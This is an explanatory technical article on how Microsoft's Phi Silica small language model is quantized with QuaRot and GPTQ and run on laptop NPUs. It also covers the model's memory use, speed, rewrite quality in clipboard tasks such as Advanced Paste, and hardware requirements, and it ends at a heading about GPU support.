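Outliers are a particular problem in activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates as it runs. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier ways of dealing with them. One is to keep the outliers at 16 bits and round only the rest, but mixing two formats complicates the arithmetic and can slow it down. Another is to scale down the activations and scale up the matching weights to compensate. A later paper, *DFRot* (2024), notes that this only moves the outliers into the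 weights.

### How QuaRot spreads out an outlier

QuaRot mixes the numbers in a vector before rounding them, so that no single number dominates. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities and institutes developed it. Two of them, Pashmina Cameron and James Hensman, also worked on Phi Silica.

The method multiplies the vector by a Hadamard matrix, a square table in which every entry is +1 or -1, scaled so that multiplying by it doesn't change a vector's length. Mathematicians call such a change a rotation, by analogy with turning an arrow in space. The matrix for four numbers is:

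```
        +1  +1  +1  +1
1/2  ×  +1  -1  +1  -1
        +1  +1  -1  -1
        +1  -1  -1  +1
```

Each row gives the signs for one of the new numbers. For (8, 0.5, -0.5, 0), the calculation is:

- ½ × (8 + 0.5 - 0.5 + 0) = 4
- ½ × (8 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 0) = 3.5
- ½ × (8 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0) = 4.5
- ½ × (8 - 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 4

The largest number is now 4.5, so the step falls to 4.5/7, or about 0.64. Rounding gives (3.86, 3.21, 4.5, 3.86), with a squared error of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the earlier error. Reversing the rotation gives (7.71, 0.64, -0.64, 0). The 8 is slightly wrong, but the small numbers are still there.

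The effect is stronger in longer vectors. In a vector of 3,072 numbers, rotation spreads an outlier over every position and divides its size by about 55, the square root of 3,072. An outlier of 100 then adds or subtracts only about 1.8 at each position.

A rotation can also create an outlier where there was none before. For example, the same matrix turns (4, 3.5, 4.5, 4) into (8, 0.5, -0.5, 0). QuaRot randomly flips some of the matrix's signs, which makes this very unlikely in a long vector.

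The choice of rotation affects how much accuracy the model loses. Ashkboos and colleagues tested QuaRot on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 5.47 in the original model to 6.10 with 4-bit numbers throughout and Hadamard matrices, and to 7.45 with 4-bit numbers throughout and arbitrary random rotations.

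### Why the network still gives the same answer

Rotating the numbers inside a network would normally change its output. QuaRot prevents this by rotating the weights to match. Suppose a layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, and Q is the rotation. Its reverse is Qᵀ, and doing one after the other changes nothing, so:

(xQ)(QᵀW) = x(QQᵀ)W = xW

Multiplying the example vector (8, 0.5, -0.5, 0) by the weights (1, 2, -2, 4), position by position, and adding the results gives 8 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 10. The rotated vector (4, 3.5, 4.5, 4) and the rotated weights (2.5, -3.5, 0.5, 2.5) also give 10 - 12.25 + 2.25 + 10 = 10. Rounding the vector changes the result to 8 without rotation, but only to about 10.3 with it.

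Most of these rotations take no time when the model runs. Engineers calculate QᵀW in advance and store it in place of W. They also rotate the matrices at the end of each block, so that its output is in the form the next block needs. That leaves one rotation at the start of the network and a reverse rotation at the end, which Microsoft built into Phi Silica's embedding table and language model head.

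Between blocks, the network also normalizes each vector by dividing it by its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so the result is the same whether the network rotates before or after this step. Normalization usually multiplies each position by its own learned factor too, which would make the order matter, so QuaRot moves those factors into the neighbouring weights before rotating.

This shortcut doesn't work for some calculations inside a block, so the full method adds a few rotations that run every time the model does. Ashkboos and colleagues found that these added at most 7% overhead on the 4-bit layers they tested. Microsoft's account of Phi Silica mentions only rotations built into the stored model. The extra rotations mainly help with rounding activations to 4 bits, which Phi Silica doesn't do.

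### What Microsoft used in Phi Silica

QuaRot can reduce a whole model to 4 bits, including its weights, activations and KV cache, but Microsoft kept Phi Silica's activations at 16 bits. Microsoft attributes its changes to the method to limits in the NPU's software. The QuaRot paper also shows how much accuracy Phi Silica might have lost with 4-bit activations. Ashkboos and colleagues tried the method on Phi-3-mini, which is closely related to the model Phi Silica is based on. Its average score on six tests fell from 73.1% to 66.3% with everything at 4 bits, but was effectively unchanged at 8 bits, at 73.2%. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, lost only about one point at 4 bits, so small models seem to lose more accuracy.

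Rounding only the weights does much less damage. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.99 when the researchers simply rounded each weight to the nearest 4-bit value. It rose only to 5.60 when they combined QuaRot with GPTQ, an existing method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors so far. Microsoft used the same combination for Phi Silica:

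| Part of the model | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| **Most weight matrices** | Rotated them and stored them as 4-bit integers, with a separate step for each channel (a row or column of the matrix) |
| **4 to 8 of the 128 weight matrices** | Stored them as 8-bit integers, because they had larger rounding errors |
| **Activations** | Rounded them to 16-bit integers |
| **Linear layers** | Converted them to 1×1 convolutions |
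| **Embedding table** | Built in the first rotation |
| **Language model head** | Built in the reverse rotation and stored the weights in 4 bits, with a separate step for each block of weights |

The 8-bit matrices are a compromise between size and accuracy. If they are of average size, each adds about 14 MB, so eight add little more than 100 MB. Storing all 128 this way would nearly double the size of the model. Microsoft recommends using the technique sparingly.

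A 16-bit activation can take 65,536 values, so outliers do much less harm than they would at 4 bits. They can still do harm because the NPU version fixes the range for each set of activations in advance, whereas the method in the QuaRot paper calculates a new step for each token as the model runs. Microsoft gives its fixed ranges as one reason for keeping a few weight matrices at 8 bits.

Linear layers, which multiply vectors by weight matrices, make up most of the network. Microsoft converted linear layers to 1×1 convolutions because these ran faster on the NPU software of the time, perhaps because that software had better support for image processing. A convolution is an image-processing operation that calculates each point of a new image from a small patch of the old one. With a 1×1 patch, it uses only the numbers at a single point, so if each token is treated as a point, the calculation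 is the same as in a linear layer.

### How much accuracy did the model lose?

Microsoft published scores from 12 multiple-choice tests, taken before and after it reduced the model's weights to 4 bits. PIQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag test everyday reasoning, and the two ARC tests contain school science questions. The other seven are subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

| Test | Original model (%) | 4-bit weights (%) | Change (points) |
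|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIQA | 80.47 | 79.76 | -0.71 |
| WinoGrande | 72.77 | 72.38 | -0.39 |
| ARC Challenge | 63.48 | 60.49 | -2.99 |
| ARC Easy | 85.69 | 82.74 | -2.95 |
| HellaSwag | 77.14 | 75.13 | -2.01 |
| Abstract algebra | 45.00 | 38.00 | -7.00 |
| Business ethics | 76.00 | 73.00 | -3.00 |
| College computer science | 57.00 | 48.00 | -9.00 |
| College mathematics | 40.00 | 38.00 | -2.00 |
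| Conceptual physics | 71.91 | 67.23 | -4.68 |
| Formal logic | 53.97 | 50.00 | -3.97 |
| Machine learning | 57.14 | 52.67 | -4.47 |

Every score fell, by an average of 3.6 points. The average drop was 1.8 points on the first five tests and 4.9 on the MMLU subjects. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 20 points to 13 in abstract algebra.

Chance may have exaggerated some of the larger drops. The abstract algebra and college computer science tests have only 100 questions each, so the drops amount to seven and nine questions. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since correct answers across the seven MMLU subjects fell from 519 to 477 out of 873.

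Microsoft's own table contradicts its conclusion that it made these gains "without compromises in quality or functionality". Elsewhere in the post, Microsoft describes "minimal accuracy loss", which is reasonable for PIQA and WinoGrande but understates the loss on college computer science.

The loss still seems worth accepting, because a 16-bit model that fit in 1.9 GB would have only about 950 million parameters and would probably have lost far more than 3.6 points. The weaker results in academic subjects also matter little to someone who wants to tidy up a message. However, none of the 12 tests requires the model to write or edit anything, and all are in English, although Microsoft wanted high accuracy in several languages.

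The table also doesn't describe the finished product exactly. For these tests, Microsoft rounded the weights but left the activations as ordinary floating-point numbers. Rounding the activations could have lowered the scores further.

### Reading the prompt in chunks

NPU software usually requires developers to set in advance how many tokens it will process at once. If Microsoft had prepared the network for 2,048 tokens, even a short request would have taken up all 2,048 places, most of them filled with padding. Preparing it for fewer would have made short requests faster but ruled out long ones.

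Microsoft solved this by dividing the prompt into chunks of 64 tokens. A 150-token prompt takes three chunks, the last with 22 real tokens and 42 padding tokens. The note to Tom in the previous section and its saved instruction total roughly 40 tokens, so they would probably fit in one chunk.

The model processes the chunks in order and adds each one's keys and values to the KV cache, so later chunks can still use earlier ones. Microsoft calls this a "sliding window". The term more often describes models that ignore all but the most recent tokens, which Phi Silica doesn't do here.

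Processing the prompt in chunks requires a cache that can grow, which was difficult on the NPU. When context processing ran entirely there, the network could read the cache but not add to it, so the prompt couldn't be longer than a single chunk. After trying several ways of dividing the work, Microsoft moved only the attention step to the CPU. The two phases can then share one cache, which context processing fills and token iteration extends. This uses more of the CPU than an all-NPU design but keeps most of the power savings.

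### How the KV cache grows

Microsoft's post states that the cache "scales quadratically with the context length", which would mean that doubling the text quadruples the memory. In fact the cache grows linearly, because each token adds the same amount of data. If Phi Silica has the dimensions given in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* for Phi-3-mini, each token adds a key and a value of 3,072 numbers in each of 32 layers:

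2 × 32 × 3,072 = 196,608 numbers

At 16 bits per value, Phi Silica's cache would take about 0.4 MB per token, or about 0.8 GB for 2,000 tokens and 1.6 GB for 4,000. Microsoft doesn't give the cache's precision, so the real figures may be lower.

The computation for attention grows quadratically with the number of tokens. Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000. Microsoft may have confused this with the size of the cache, which grows linearly. The cache is still large compared with the 1.9 GB of weights, so keeping a single copy saves a lot of memory.

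### Other memory savings

Microsoft wanted to keep Phi Silica in memory between requests so that users wouldn't have to wait for it to load. To do this, it had to reduce the memory the model used even when idle.

The largest saving came from sharing weights. Phi Silica has one version of the network for context processing and another for token iteration. Each originally had its own copy of the weights. Pointing them to a single copy halved memory use, according to Microsoft, and made the model start faster.

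Microsoft also left the embedding table in a memory-mapped file, so the program can read parts of it from disk as needed. With Phi-3-mini's dimensions, the whole table would take about 200 MB at 16 bits per value, but the row for one token takes only about 6 KB. A third change stopped ONNX Runtime, the Microsoft software that runs the network, from reserving more memory than it needed.

Microsoft reports that these changes and the 4-bit model together reduced memory use by about 60%, but doesn't state the starting point. It was probably an early 4-bit version with two copies of the weights rather than the 16-bit model. Sharing one copy would account for most of the 60%, whereas going from 16-bit to 4-bit storage would alone cut the weights' size by 75%.

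### What changed after 2024

Later versions of Phi Silica added two techniques that don't appear in the 2024 post. Microsoft's *Phi Silica Transparency Note* lists both as available when the model runs on an NPU, but not when it runs on a graphics chip, which is a newer option.

Speculative decoding makes token iteration faster. A smaller draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and Microsoft explains that the main model then checks them in parallel. Suppose the draft model predicts "Could we meet on Monday" and the main model's choices differ only in the last word, "Friday". In the usual form of the technique, the program keeps the first four words, replaces "Monday" with "Friday", and continues from there. If each word is one token, this produces five tokens with one pass through the main model's weights instead of five passes.

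The gain depends on how often the draft model predicts correctly. Spelling corrections should be easier to predict than creative rewrites, because most of the answer repeats the original text. The draft model also needs additional memory. Microsoft doesn't give the draft model's size or the share of its predictions that the main model accepts.

Prompt compression lets the model handle longer prompts in the same context window. Microsoft doesn't explain its method. Programs can compress a prompt by removing words that seem unimportant or by replacing passages with shorter representations, but either approach could lose a detail.

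Microsoft's *Enabling multimodal functionality for Phi Silica* (April 2025) describes a way for Phi Silica to take images as input without changing its weights. An existing image model analyses the picture, and a small added network of 80 million parameters converts the result into vectors that Phi Silica can process. The language model still used 4-bit weights and QuaRot, so these vectors had to go through the same rotation as the text to match the rotated weights.

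From 2025, developers could specialise the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a project to generate classroom quizzes, Microsoft (2025) trained about 1% as many parameters as full retraining would. It trained the add-on on the quantized model, so the add-on could learn to work with the rounded weights. The number of questions rejected for breaking rules such as length limits fell by 75%. A similar add-on might improve spelling correction in Advanced Paste, but Microsoft hasn't announced one.

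Microsoft also applied what it had learned to Mu, a model of 330 million parameters designed for NPUs from the start. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) reports that it uses mainly 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which is practical for a model this small.

QuaRot chooses its rotation at random, while two later methods, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, use training to find a better one and achieve significant improvements, according to *DFRot*. Microsoft hasn't said whether Phi Silica uses either of them.

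Microsoft publishes little about the model's routine updates. A notice for Qualcomm-powered PCs mentions only "improvements", and Microsoft now lists a component named Phi Silica J32 alongside Phi Silica without explaining the difference. The model Advanced Paste uses today may therefore have a different mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights from the one described in 2024.

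## How fast and how capable is it on clipboard text?

Going by the last speeds Microsoft published, Phi Silica should correct a sentence in a second or two and rewrite a short email in about ten seconds. It can rewrite up to about 1,000 words of English at once. It writes fluently but sometimes changes the meaning, even when the text is a single sentence.

### Microsoft's speed and energy figures

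Microsoft released two sets of figures in 2024. VentureBeat (2024) reported the first in May, before Copilot+ PCs went on sale, and Microsoft published the second in a technical post in December.

| | May 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Copilot+ PC, chip not specified | Copilot+ PC with a Snapdragon X Elite |
| **Processing the prompt** | 650 tokens per second | 230 milliseconds to the first token, for short prompts |
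| **Generating the answer** | About 27 tokens per second, on the CPU | Up to 20 tokens per second, mainly on the NPU |
| **Power or energy** | About 1.5 watts | 4.8 milliwatt-hours for processing the prompt |

Phi Silica's figure of 650 tokens per second is almost certainly the speed at which the model processes the prompt. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft to ship Phi Silica small language model (SLM)* (2024) quotes Microsoft's wording, which links the figure to prompt processing on the NPU. VentureBeat describes it as "first token latency", which can't be right because latency is a length of time.

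The December figure of 230 milliseconds is the time to first token, which depends on the length of the prompt. *HeteroMosaic* (2026), a paper on running language models on AMD chips, defines this as the time to process the whole prompt and produce one token. Microsoft doesn't say how long its "short prompts" were. At 650 tokens per second, a single chunk of 64 tokens would take about 100 milliseconds, so either the December version was slower or fixed overheads took up the rest of the time.

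The energy figures are also inconsistent. At 1.5 watts, the model would take about 11.5 seconds to use 4.8 milliwatt-hours. It could process about 7,500 tokens in that time at the May speed, but in December it accepted only about 2,000 at once, so the two figures must come from different tests. The December figure of 4.8 milliwatt-hours might describe a full 2,000-token prompt, which would take about three seconds at roughly 5.6 watts. The amount is small either way, since a 50 watt-hour laptop battery could supply it about 10,000 times, though generating the answer takes more energy.

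Generation was slower in December than in May. Between those dates, Microsoft moved generation from the CPU to the NPU, which it says improved power consumption by 56%. Microsoft probably gave up some speed to save battery and keep the CPU free for other programs, but the model also changed, so the slowdown may have other causes.

### Measurements on newer chips

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published similar figures for Phi Silica on Intel or AMD chips, or newer ones for Qualcomm's. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) reports that phone NPUs running small models processed prompts at hundreds or thousands of tokens per second but generated answers at only tens. Phi Silica's 2024 figures show the same gap. A newer NPU may therefore not speed up a long rewrite much, because most of the wait is for the answer.

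On AMD laptop chips, the clearest benefit of using the NPU is lower energy use. In a *TileFuse* (2026) experiment, moving most of the prompt processing to the NPU cut energy use by 64.6% on a Ryzen AI 7 350 and by 52.8% on a Ryzen AI 9 HX 370. The experiment used a 4,096-token prompt and Llama 3 8B, a model more than twice the size of Phi Silica. *FastTPS* (2026) reports timings on AMD's Ryzen AI 300 chips for Phi-3-mini, which is more closely related to Phi Silica, but leaves out the CPU's share of the work. Phi Silica's 2024 design runs several steps on the CPU, so timings like these would understate how long a paste takes.

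Waiting times may also vary between Intel and Qualcomm PCs. In Microsoft's *How to Build On-Device AI Apps on Copilot+ PCs*, a member of the Surface marketing team describes building an app on both in early 2026. A small request every three minutes kept response times steady on Intel, but warming up the model in advance made the software unstable on Qualcomm. The app's models ran through Foundry Local, and Windows loads Phi Silica differently, so Advanced Paste may not have the same problems.

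The developer behind Strathweb tried Phi Silica itself in April 2025 and found it "very responsive", with decent results for its size. But his program required only a one-word answer, which is about the easiest case for speed.

### How long a paste takes

The table below combines the May speed for prompts with the December speed for answers, so the times are rough. Each input includes a short instruction.

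| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct one sentence | 60 | 20 | 1 second |
| Rewrite a short email | 250 | 200 | 10 seconds |
| Summarise a long text in a paragraph | 2,050 | 100 | 8 seconds |
| Rewrite a text of about 1,000 words | 1,750 | 1,700 | 88 seconds |

The wait depends mostly on the length of the answer. Summarising a long text takes less time than rewriting a short email, because the model processes the input quickly and generates only a paragraph.

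Twenty tokens per second is roughly 700 English words a minute, faster than most people read. That would feel quick in a chat window, where words appear as the model produces them. Advanced Paste probably waits for the complete answer, so the same speed feels slower there. According to Microsoft's guide, users can cancel a Paste with AI request that takes too long.

Speculative decoding, which Microsoft added later, should shorten these times. Microsoft hasn't published the gain, but suppose each pass through the main model produces two tokens on average and the draft model makes each pass take a fifth longer. The speed would rise from 20 to about 33 tokens per second (20 × 2 ÷ 1.2). The email would then take 6 seconds and the 1,000-word rewrite about 50 seconds.

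Low memory and content filtering can also lengthen the wait. When a PC runs short of memory, Windows may unload the model, and the next request has to wait for it to reload, according to Microsoft's platform card for Phi Silica, a document on the model's uses and limits. Microsoft also notes that the model usually runs faster when a program requests the complete answer instead of receiving it piece by piece, because Windows then runs the content filter less often.

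### How much text fits

The platform card gives Phi Silica's context window as about 3,500 tokens. Microsoft's December 2024 post gave 2,000, with 4,000 to follow, and the Surface team's article gives about 4,000. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference between 3,500 and 4,000, so 3,500 is the safer number to plan with.

If Phi Silica averages three to four characters per token in English, 3,500 tokens come to about 1,750 to 2,300 English words. An Apple engineer assumes that ratio for Apple's on-device model, along with one character per token in Japanese or Chinese, in the forum thread *InferenceError referencing context length in FoundationModels framework*. Phi Silica divides text differently, so the ratio may not hold.

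All of that space is not available for the copied text. As IBM's *Techniques for overcoming context length limitations* (2025) explains, a model's limit covers the input plus the generated output. A rewrite is usually about as long as the original, so the text has to fit twice:

- 3,500 tokens in total, less 100 for the instruction, leaves 3,400.
- Half of that, 1,700 tokens, is available for the original, which is about 850 to 1,100 English words.
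- A summary of 200 tokens would leave 3,200 for the original, or about 1,600 to 2,100 words.

A 2,000-token rewrite would take about 100 seconds at the December speed, but it probably wouldn't finish, because the original and the rewrite together need 4,000 tokens. In Japanese or Chinese, the limit for a rewrite would be about 1,700 characters. Prompt compression may allow somewhat longer text, at the risk of losing details.

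If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, Windows can return an error. Microsoft also warns that the model may cut off part of the content or give an incomplete answer. In a paste tool, an incomplete result is worse than an error because it can look finished. A summary might leave out the second half of a report, or a rewrite might stop early, so the end of the text is the first thing to check in the preview.

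Longer texts have to be processed in pieces. Apple's *Managing the on-device foundation model's context window* recommends summarising each piece separately, then combining the summaries and summarising again. It also suggests including the previous summary with each new piece to give the model context from earlier pieces. A 6,000-token article could require two pieces and three 200-token summaries, which would take about 40 seconds at the 2024 speeds. Advanced Paste users would probably have to split the text themselves, since khmyznikov's summary of the draft lists no function for it.

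### How good are the rewrites?

Public evaluations of Phi Silica include the 2024 scores from before and after quantization and a test of its rewriting that five Microsoft employees published in mid-2026. Microsoft nevertheless states in its platform card that the model has no publicly released evaluation metrics.

*Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares Phi Silica with GPT-5-Chat, a large online model from OpenAI, on about 1,000 pieces of text from public slide decks. It also tests a version of Phi Silica that the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA on 93,000 rewrites by GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5-Chat scored all the results from 1 to 5, using written criteria that the researchers based on human judgements.

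| | Phi Silica | Fine-tuned Phi Silica | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Keeping the meaning** | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| **Avoiding invented content** | 4.27 | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| **Tone** | 4.10 | 4.52 | 4.49 |
| **Novelty and diversity** | 3.59 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| **Grammar and fluency** | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.98 |
| **Preferred to GPT-5-Chat's version** | 22% | 30% | – |

The first column is probably the best guide to Advanced Paste, because khmyznikov's draft uses the general model and doesn't mention an add-on for rewriting. The general model lost 76% of the direct comparisons, although its scores were fairly high. A slight difference is enough to decide a direct comparison, and only 1.5% ended in a tie, so most of the losing rewrites may still have been usable. GPT-5-Chat may also have preferred its own style. In some smaller samples, Phi Silica won only 12–13% of the time.

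Some of the mistakes were serious, though. One text advised checking the "track record on obligations" of an LSP, which could mean a logistics or language provider, and Phi Silica changed the obligations to debts. In a text about how A.A. is organised, it changed "A.A." to "Al-Anon", a separate organisation for the families and friends of alcoholics. That rewrite was also clumsy, with "enough" twice in one sentence. Neither change of meaning is a grammatical mistake, so someone checking only the grammar could miss both.

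The fine-tuned version got "A.A." right, but it turned a list reading "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" into "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". Tadimeti and colleagues present this as an improvement in vocabulary, but it could cause expensive mistakes in a parts catalogue, since two parts can be compatible with the same machine without being interchangeable.

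The study also suggests that short saved prompts work better. The researchers first used long instructions with many examples, as they would for a large model, and Phi Silica's results got much worse. They also noticed that the model often swapped words too literally in very short texts, while the longest texts, up to 1,000 characters, remained difficult. These were impressions from development, not separate measurements. But 1,000 characters is only about 170 words, so quality may fall long before a text reaches the context limit.

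The paper also gives Phi Silica's size as 3.3 billion parameters, which matches VentureBeat's figure from 2024. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take about 1.65 GB.

### Which clipboard tasks suit it?

The best evidence on individual tasks comes from a related model. *WRAVAL* (Benedict, Butler and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested a 4-bit version of Phi-3.5 on nine kinds of rewriting. One language model wrote the test sentences, and another scored the results. The table below gives the scores out of 100.

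| Task | Likely fit | Evidence on Phi Silica | Score of 4-bit Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| **Spelling and grammar** | Good | Near-perfect fluency in its rewrites | 93.1 |
| **Main points of a short text** | Good | Windows has a built-in summary function; no published score | 93.0 |
| **Change of tone** | Fairly good | Lower score for tone than for meaning or fluency | 82.2 (professional), 87.7 (casual) |
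| **Shortening a message** | Mixed | No published score | 61.2 |
| **Simple table** | Uncertain | Windows has a built-in table function; no published score | – |
| **Long document** | Poor | Small context window; longer slide texts were difficult | – |
| **Code** | Probably poor | Absent from the uses in Microsoft's current platform card | – |
| **Exact data conversion** | Poor | Changed names and terms in short rewrites | – |
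| **Less common languages** | Uncertain | Microsoft warns that quality varies by language | – |

Correcting spelling and grammar is the safest use of Phi Silica. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small online model from Anthropic, scored 94.0 for proofreading, less than a point above Phi-3.5, and 97.9 for shortening, almost 37 points above it. Haiku 3.5 dates from 2024, so a current online model might do better. The evidence for Phi Silica is also less direct than it looks, because writing a fluent sentence is easier than finding every mistake in someone else's.

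The model is much better at extracting key points than at shortening text, perhaps because a shortened text must still be a complete message. A user who gets poor results from "Make this shorter" could try asking for the two or three main points instead. For longer summaries, the only evidence is weak and comes from Phi-2, an older relative. *MobiBench* (2026) reports an average score of 0.63 for Phi-2's summaries with one level of quantization and 0.51 with a heavier one. Phi Silica stores its weights more precisely than either version, so quantization should reduce the quality of its summaries less.

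Benedict and colleagues also had to check whether each model had rewritten the text at all, because some answers turned into conversation. This could easily happen with a clipboard tool. If a user copies "Can you send me the figures by Friday?" to have it corrected, the model might answer the question instead. An instruction such as "Correct the text below. Do not answer it." may help.

Advanced Paste probably can't rely on the predictable table format of the built-in Windows function, so the result depends on the user's prompt. Phi Silica should be able to handle a short table of three names and phone numbers, which is easy to check, but a long price list is too difficult for it to handle reliably and for the user to check easily.

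Microsoft's *Phi Silica in the Windows App SDK*, an early preview page, mentions solving maths problems and generating code. But the current platform card concentrates on writing, summarising and tables, and warns that highly technical language may give worse results. Phi Silica also scored lower on college computer science after quantization, which is another reason for caution, though that test didn't ask it to write a program.

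Microsoft's 2024 post lists eight languages: English, simplified Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Polish, the language in Brychczynski's translation example, isn't among them. The model may still produce Polish, but a user who can't read it well can't easily judge the result. Neither of the two rewriting studies reports separate scores for the listed languages.

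### When a fixed rule is better

Paste as JSON, Paste as Markdown and Paste as plain text are better than any language model when the copied content already has the right structure and only the notation needs to change. Phi Silica regenerates every value instead of copying it, so it can get any of them wrong.

Small error rates add up over a long conversion. If the model gets 99.9% of tokens right and its errors are independent, a 700-token answer has about a 50% chance (0.999⁷⁰⁰) of being flawless. The real error rate is unknown and may be much lower for simple copying, but one wrong digit in an account number makes the result useless. Generating 700 tokens would also take about 35 seconds at 20 tokens per second, and a long file wouldn't fit in the model's context window.

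Developers can make Phi Silica's answers more repeatable with settings that always choose the most likely token, as one of Strathweb's code examples does, but that token can still be wrong.

A language model is useful when the text has no structure that a rule could use. For example, Phi Silica could plausibly turn "Anna owes 20 euros and Ben still has to pay 35" into a table with two names and two amounts, which the user can check quickly.

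## Which PCs can run it, and how is that changing?

As of December 2026, using Phi Silica in Advanced Paste requires a Copilot+ PC with a supported version of Windows 11, and the model isn't available in China. Microsoft is testing Phi Silica on graphics cards. It plans to replace the model in late January 2027 with a newer one, Aion Instruct, which should take over the PowerToys option automatically.

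### The current requirements

Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs* product page lists three chip families: Qualcomm's Snapdragon X, Intel's Core Ultra 200V and AMD's Ryzen AI 300. Some Copilot+ PCs now use newer chips. Two Surface models from September 2026 use Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Plus, and in October Microsoft and other manufacturers began shipping models with Nvidia's RTX Spark.

A fast processor doesn't make up for a missing NPU. An expensive gaming desktop may therefore fail the test while a modest laptop passes.

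The Copilot+ label is also becoming a less reliable guide for buyers. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*, notes that Microsoft didn't use the name to market its latest Surface Pro and Surface Laptop. These PCs still meet the Copilot+ requirements, according to Huculak (2026), in *Snapdragon X2 shows where Microsoft's Windows 11 AI strategy is heading*. Microsoft hasn't dropped the name completely, since its executives were still using it in October. For someone choosing a laptop, an NPU rating of 40 TOPS or more is a better guide than the label.

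The PC also needs Windows 11 version 24H2, 25H2 or 26H1, with the latest cumulative update. *Microsoft Kicks Off Windows 11 26H2's Phased Release* (Foley, 2026) reports that version 26H2 began rolling out on 29 September. Microsoft's August notices for Phi Silica predate that release, but a routine Windows upgrade is unlikely to remove the model.

Finally, the model has to be on the PC. If it doesn't appear under Settings > System > AI Components, Microsoft recommends checking for Windows updates, making sure updates aren't paused, and restarting if necessary.

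Microsoft doesn't explain on its developer page why it excludes China. Language can't be the obstacle, because Microsoft listed simplified Chinese as one of the model's eight languages in 2024.

### How Windows updates the model

Windows Update delivers new versions of Phi Silica separately from new versions of Windows, so Microsoft can improve the model without waiting for the next big Windows release. It also publishes different packages for different chips. Two from August 2026 show how far these can diverge:

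| | Intel PCs | Qualcomm PCs with Windows 11 26H1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Component** | Phi Silica | Phi Silica J32 |
| **Version** | 1.2608.951.0 | 1.2607.840.0 |
| **Windows 11 versions** | 24H2 and 25H2 | 26H1 |
| **Update** | KB5124880 | KB5124890 |
| **Replaces** | KB5121638 | KB5103205 |

The details come from Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) and *KB5124890* (2026). Both packages install automatically. The middle part of each version number looks like a year and month. If so, the Qualcomm package dates from July, though Microsoft released it in August.

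Separate packages make sense because each manufacturer's NPU has its own software and limits. For example, Microsoft had to rearrange the 2024 model to fit the limits of Qualcomm's NPU. Windows 11 26H1 is mainly for PCs with new chips, so J32 may be the build for Qualcomm's newer NPUs.

Two Advanced Paste users with the same PowerToys version and the same saved prompt may therefore have slightly different models. If a colleague gets better results, it's worth comparing the Phi Silica entries in both PCs' Windows Update histories.

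### How many PCs qualify?

Microsoft hasn't published the share of Windows PCs that can run Phi Silica. However, more than 40% of business laptops now being built are Copilot+ PCs, or tens of millions of PCs a year, according to Pavan Davuluri, who heads Windows and devices at Microsoft. *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) reported the figure from an event on 7 October.

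Copilot+ PCs must make up a much smaller share of the PCs already in use. Microsoft's *Computex 2026* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use Windows every day. If manufacturers had sold 40 million Copilot+ PCs a year since the first ones appeared in mid-2024, the total would be about 100 million, or one for every ten daily users. Sales were probably lower at first, so the true share is likely under 10%.

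This estimate is rough, because "tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 80 million, and some people share a PC or use several. But only a very large error would change the conclusion that most PowerToys users can't select Phi Silica today.

### Phi Silica on graphics cards

In June 2026 Microsoft began letting developers run Phi Silica on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that draws a PC's images and also runs many AI models. *Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft's developer conference announcement, calls this a public preview for "capable" GPUs.

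The first supported cards were Nvidia's GeForce RTX 30 series and newer, with at least 6 GB of video memory. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features with discrete GPUs* adds that the PC had to run a Windows build from the Insider programme's Experimental Channel and have Developer Mode turned on. Developers also needed current drivers and an experimental version of the Windows App SDK, 2.2.2-experimental9, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Tests Phi Silica for Windows AI on Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The driver has to come from the GPU's manufacturer, because the one from Windows Update may be too old.

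Six gigabytes of memory is comfortably enough. The weights and a KV cache for 3,500 tokens should take roughly 3.3 GB together, which leaves room for the display and other programs.

Microsoft states in its transparency note that the GPU version uses the same weights, so the quality of the text should be the same. The differences are in how it runs:

| | NPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Low, suitable for battery use | Higher, and may shorten a laptop's battery life considerably |
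| **Other programs** | Little effect | Competes with games, video and 3D work |
| **Speculative decoding** | Yes | No |
| **Prompt compression** | Yes | No |
| **Managing the model** | Windows manages it | Downloaded on demand; the user can remove it |

Microsoft also lists slower responses as a drawback of GPUs, but a good desktop card may not be slower. Graphics cards usually have much faster memory than laptops do, which could more than make up for the lack of speculative decoding. Microsoft notes that speed depends on the GPU's generation, its memory and what else it is doing.

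### Does PowerToys accept a GPU?

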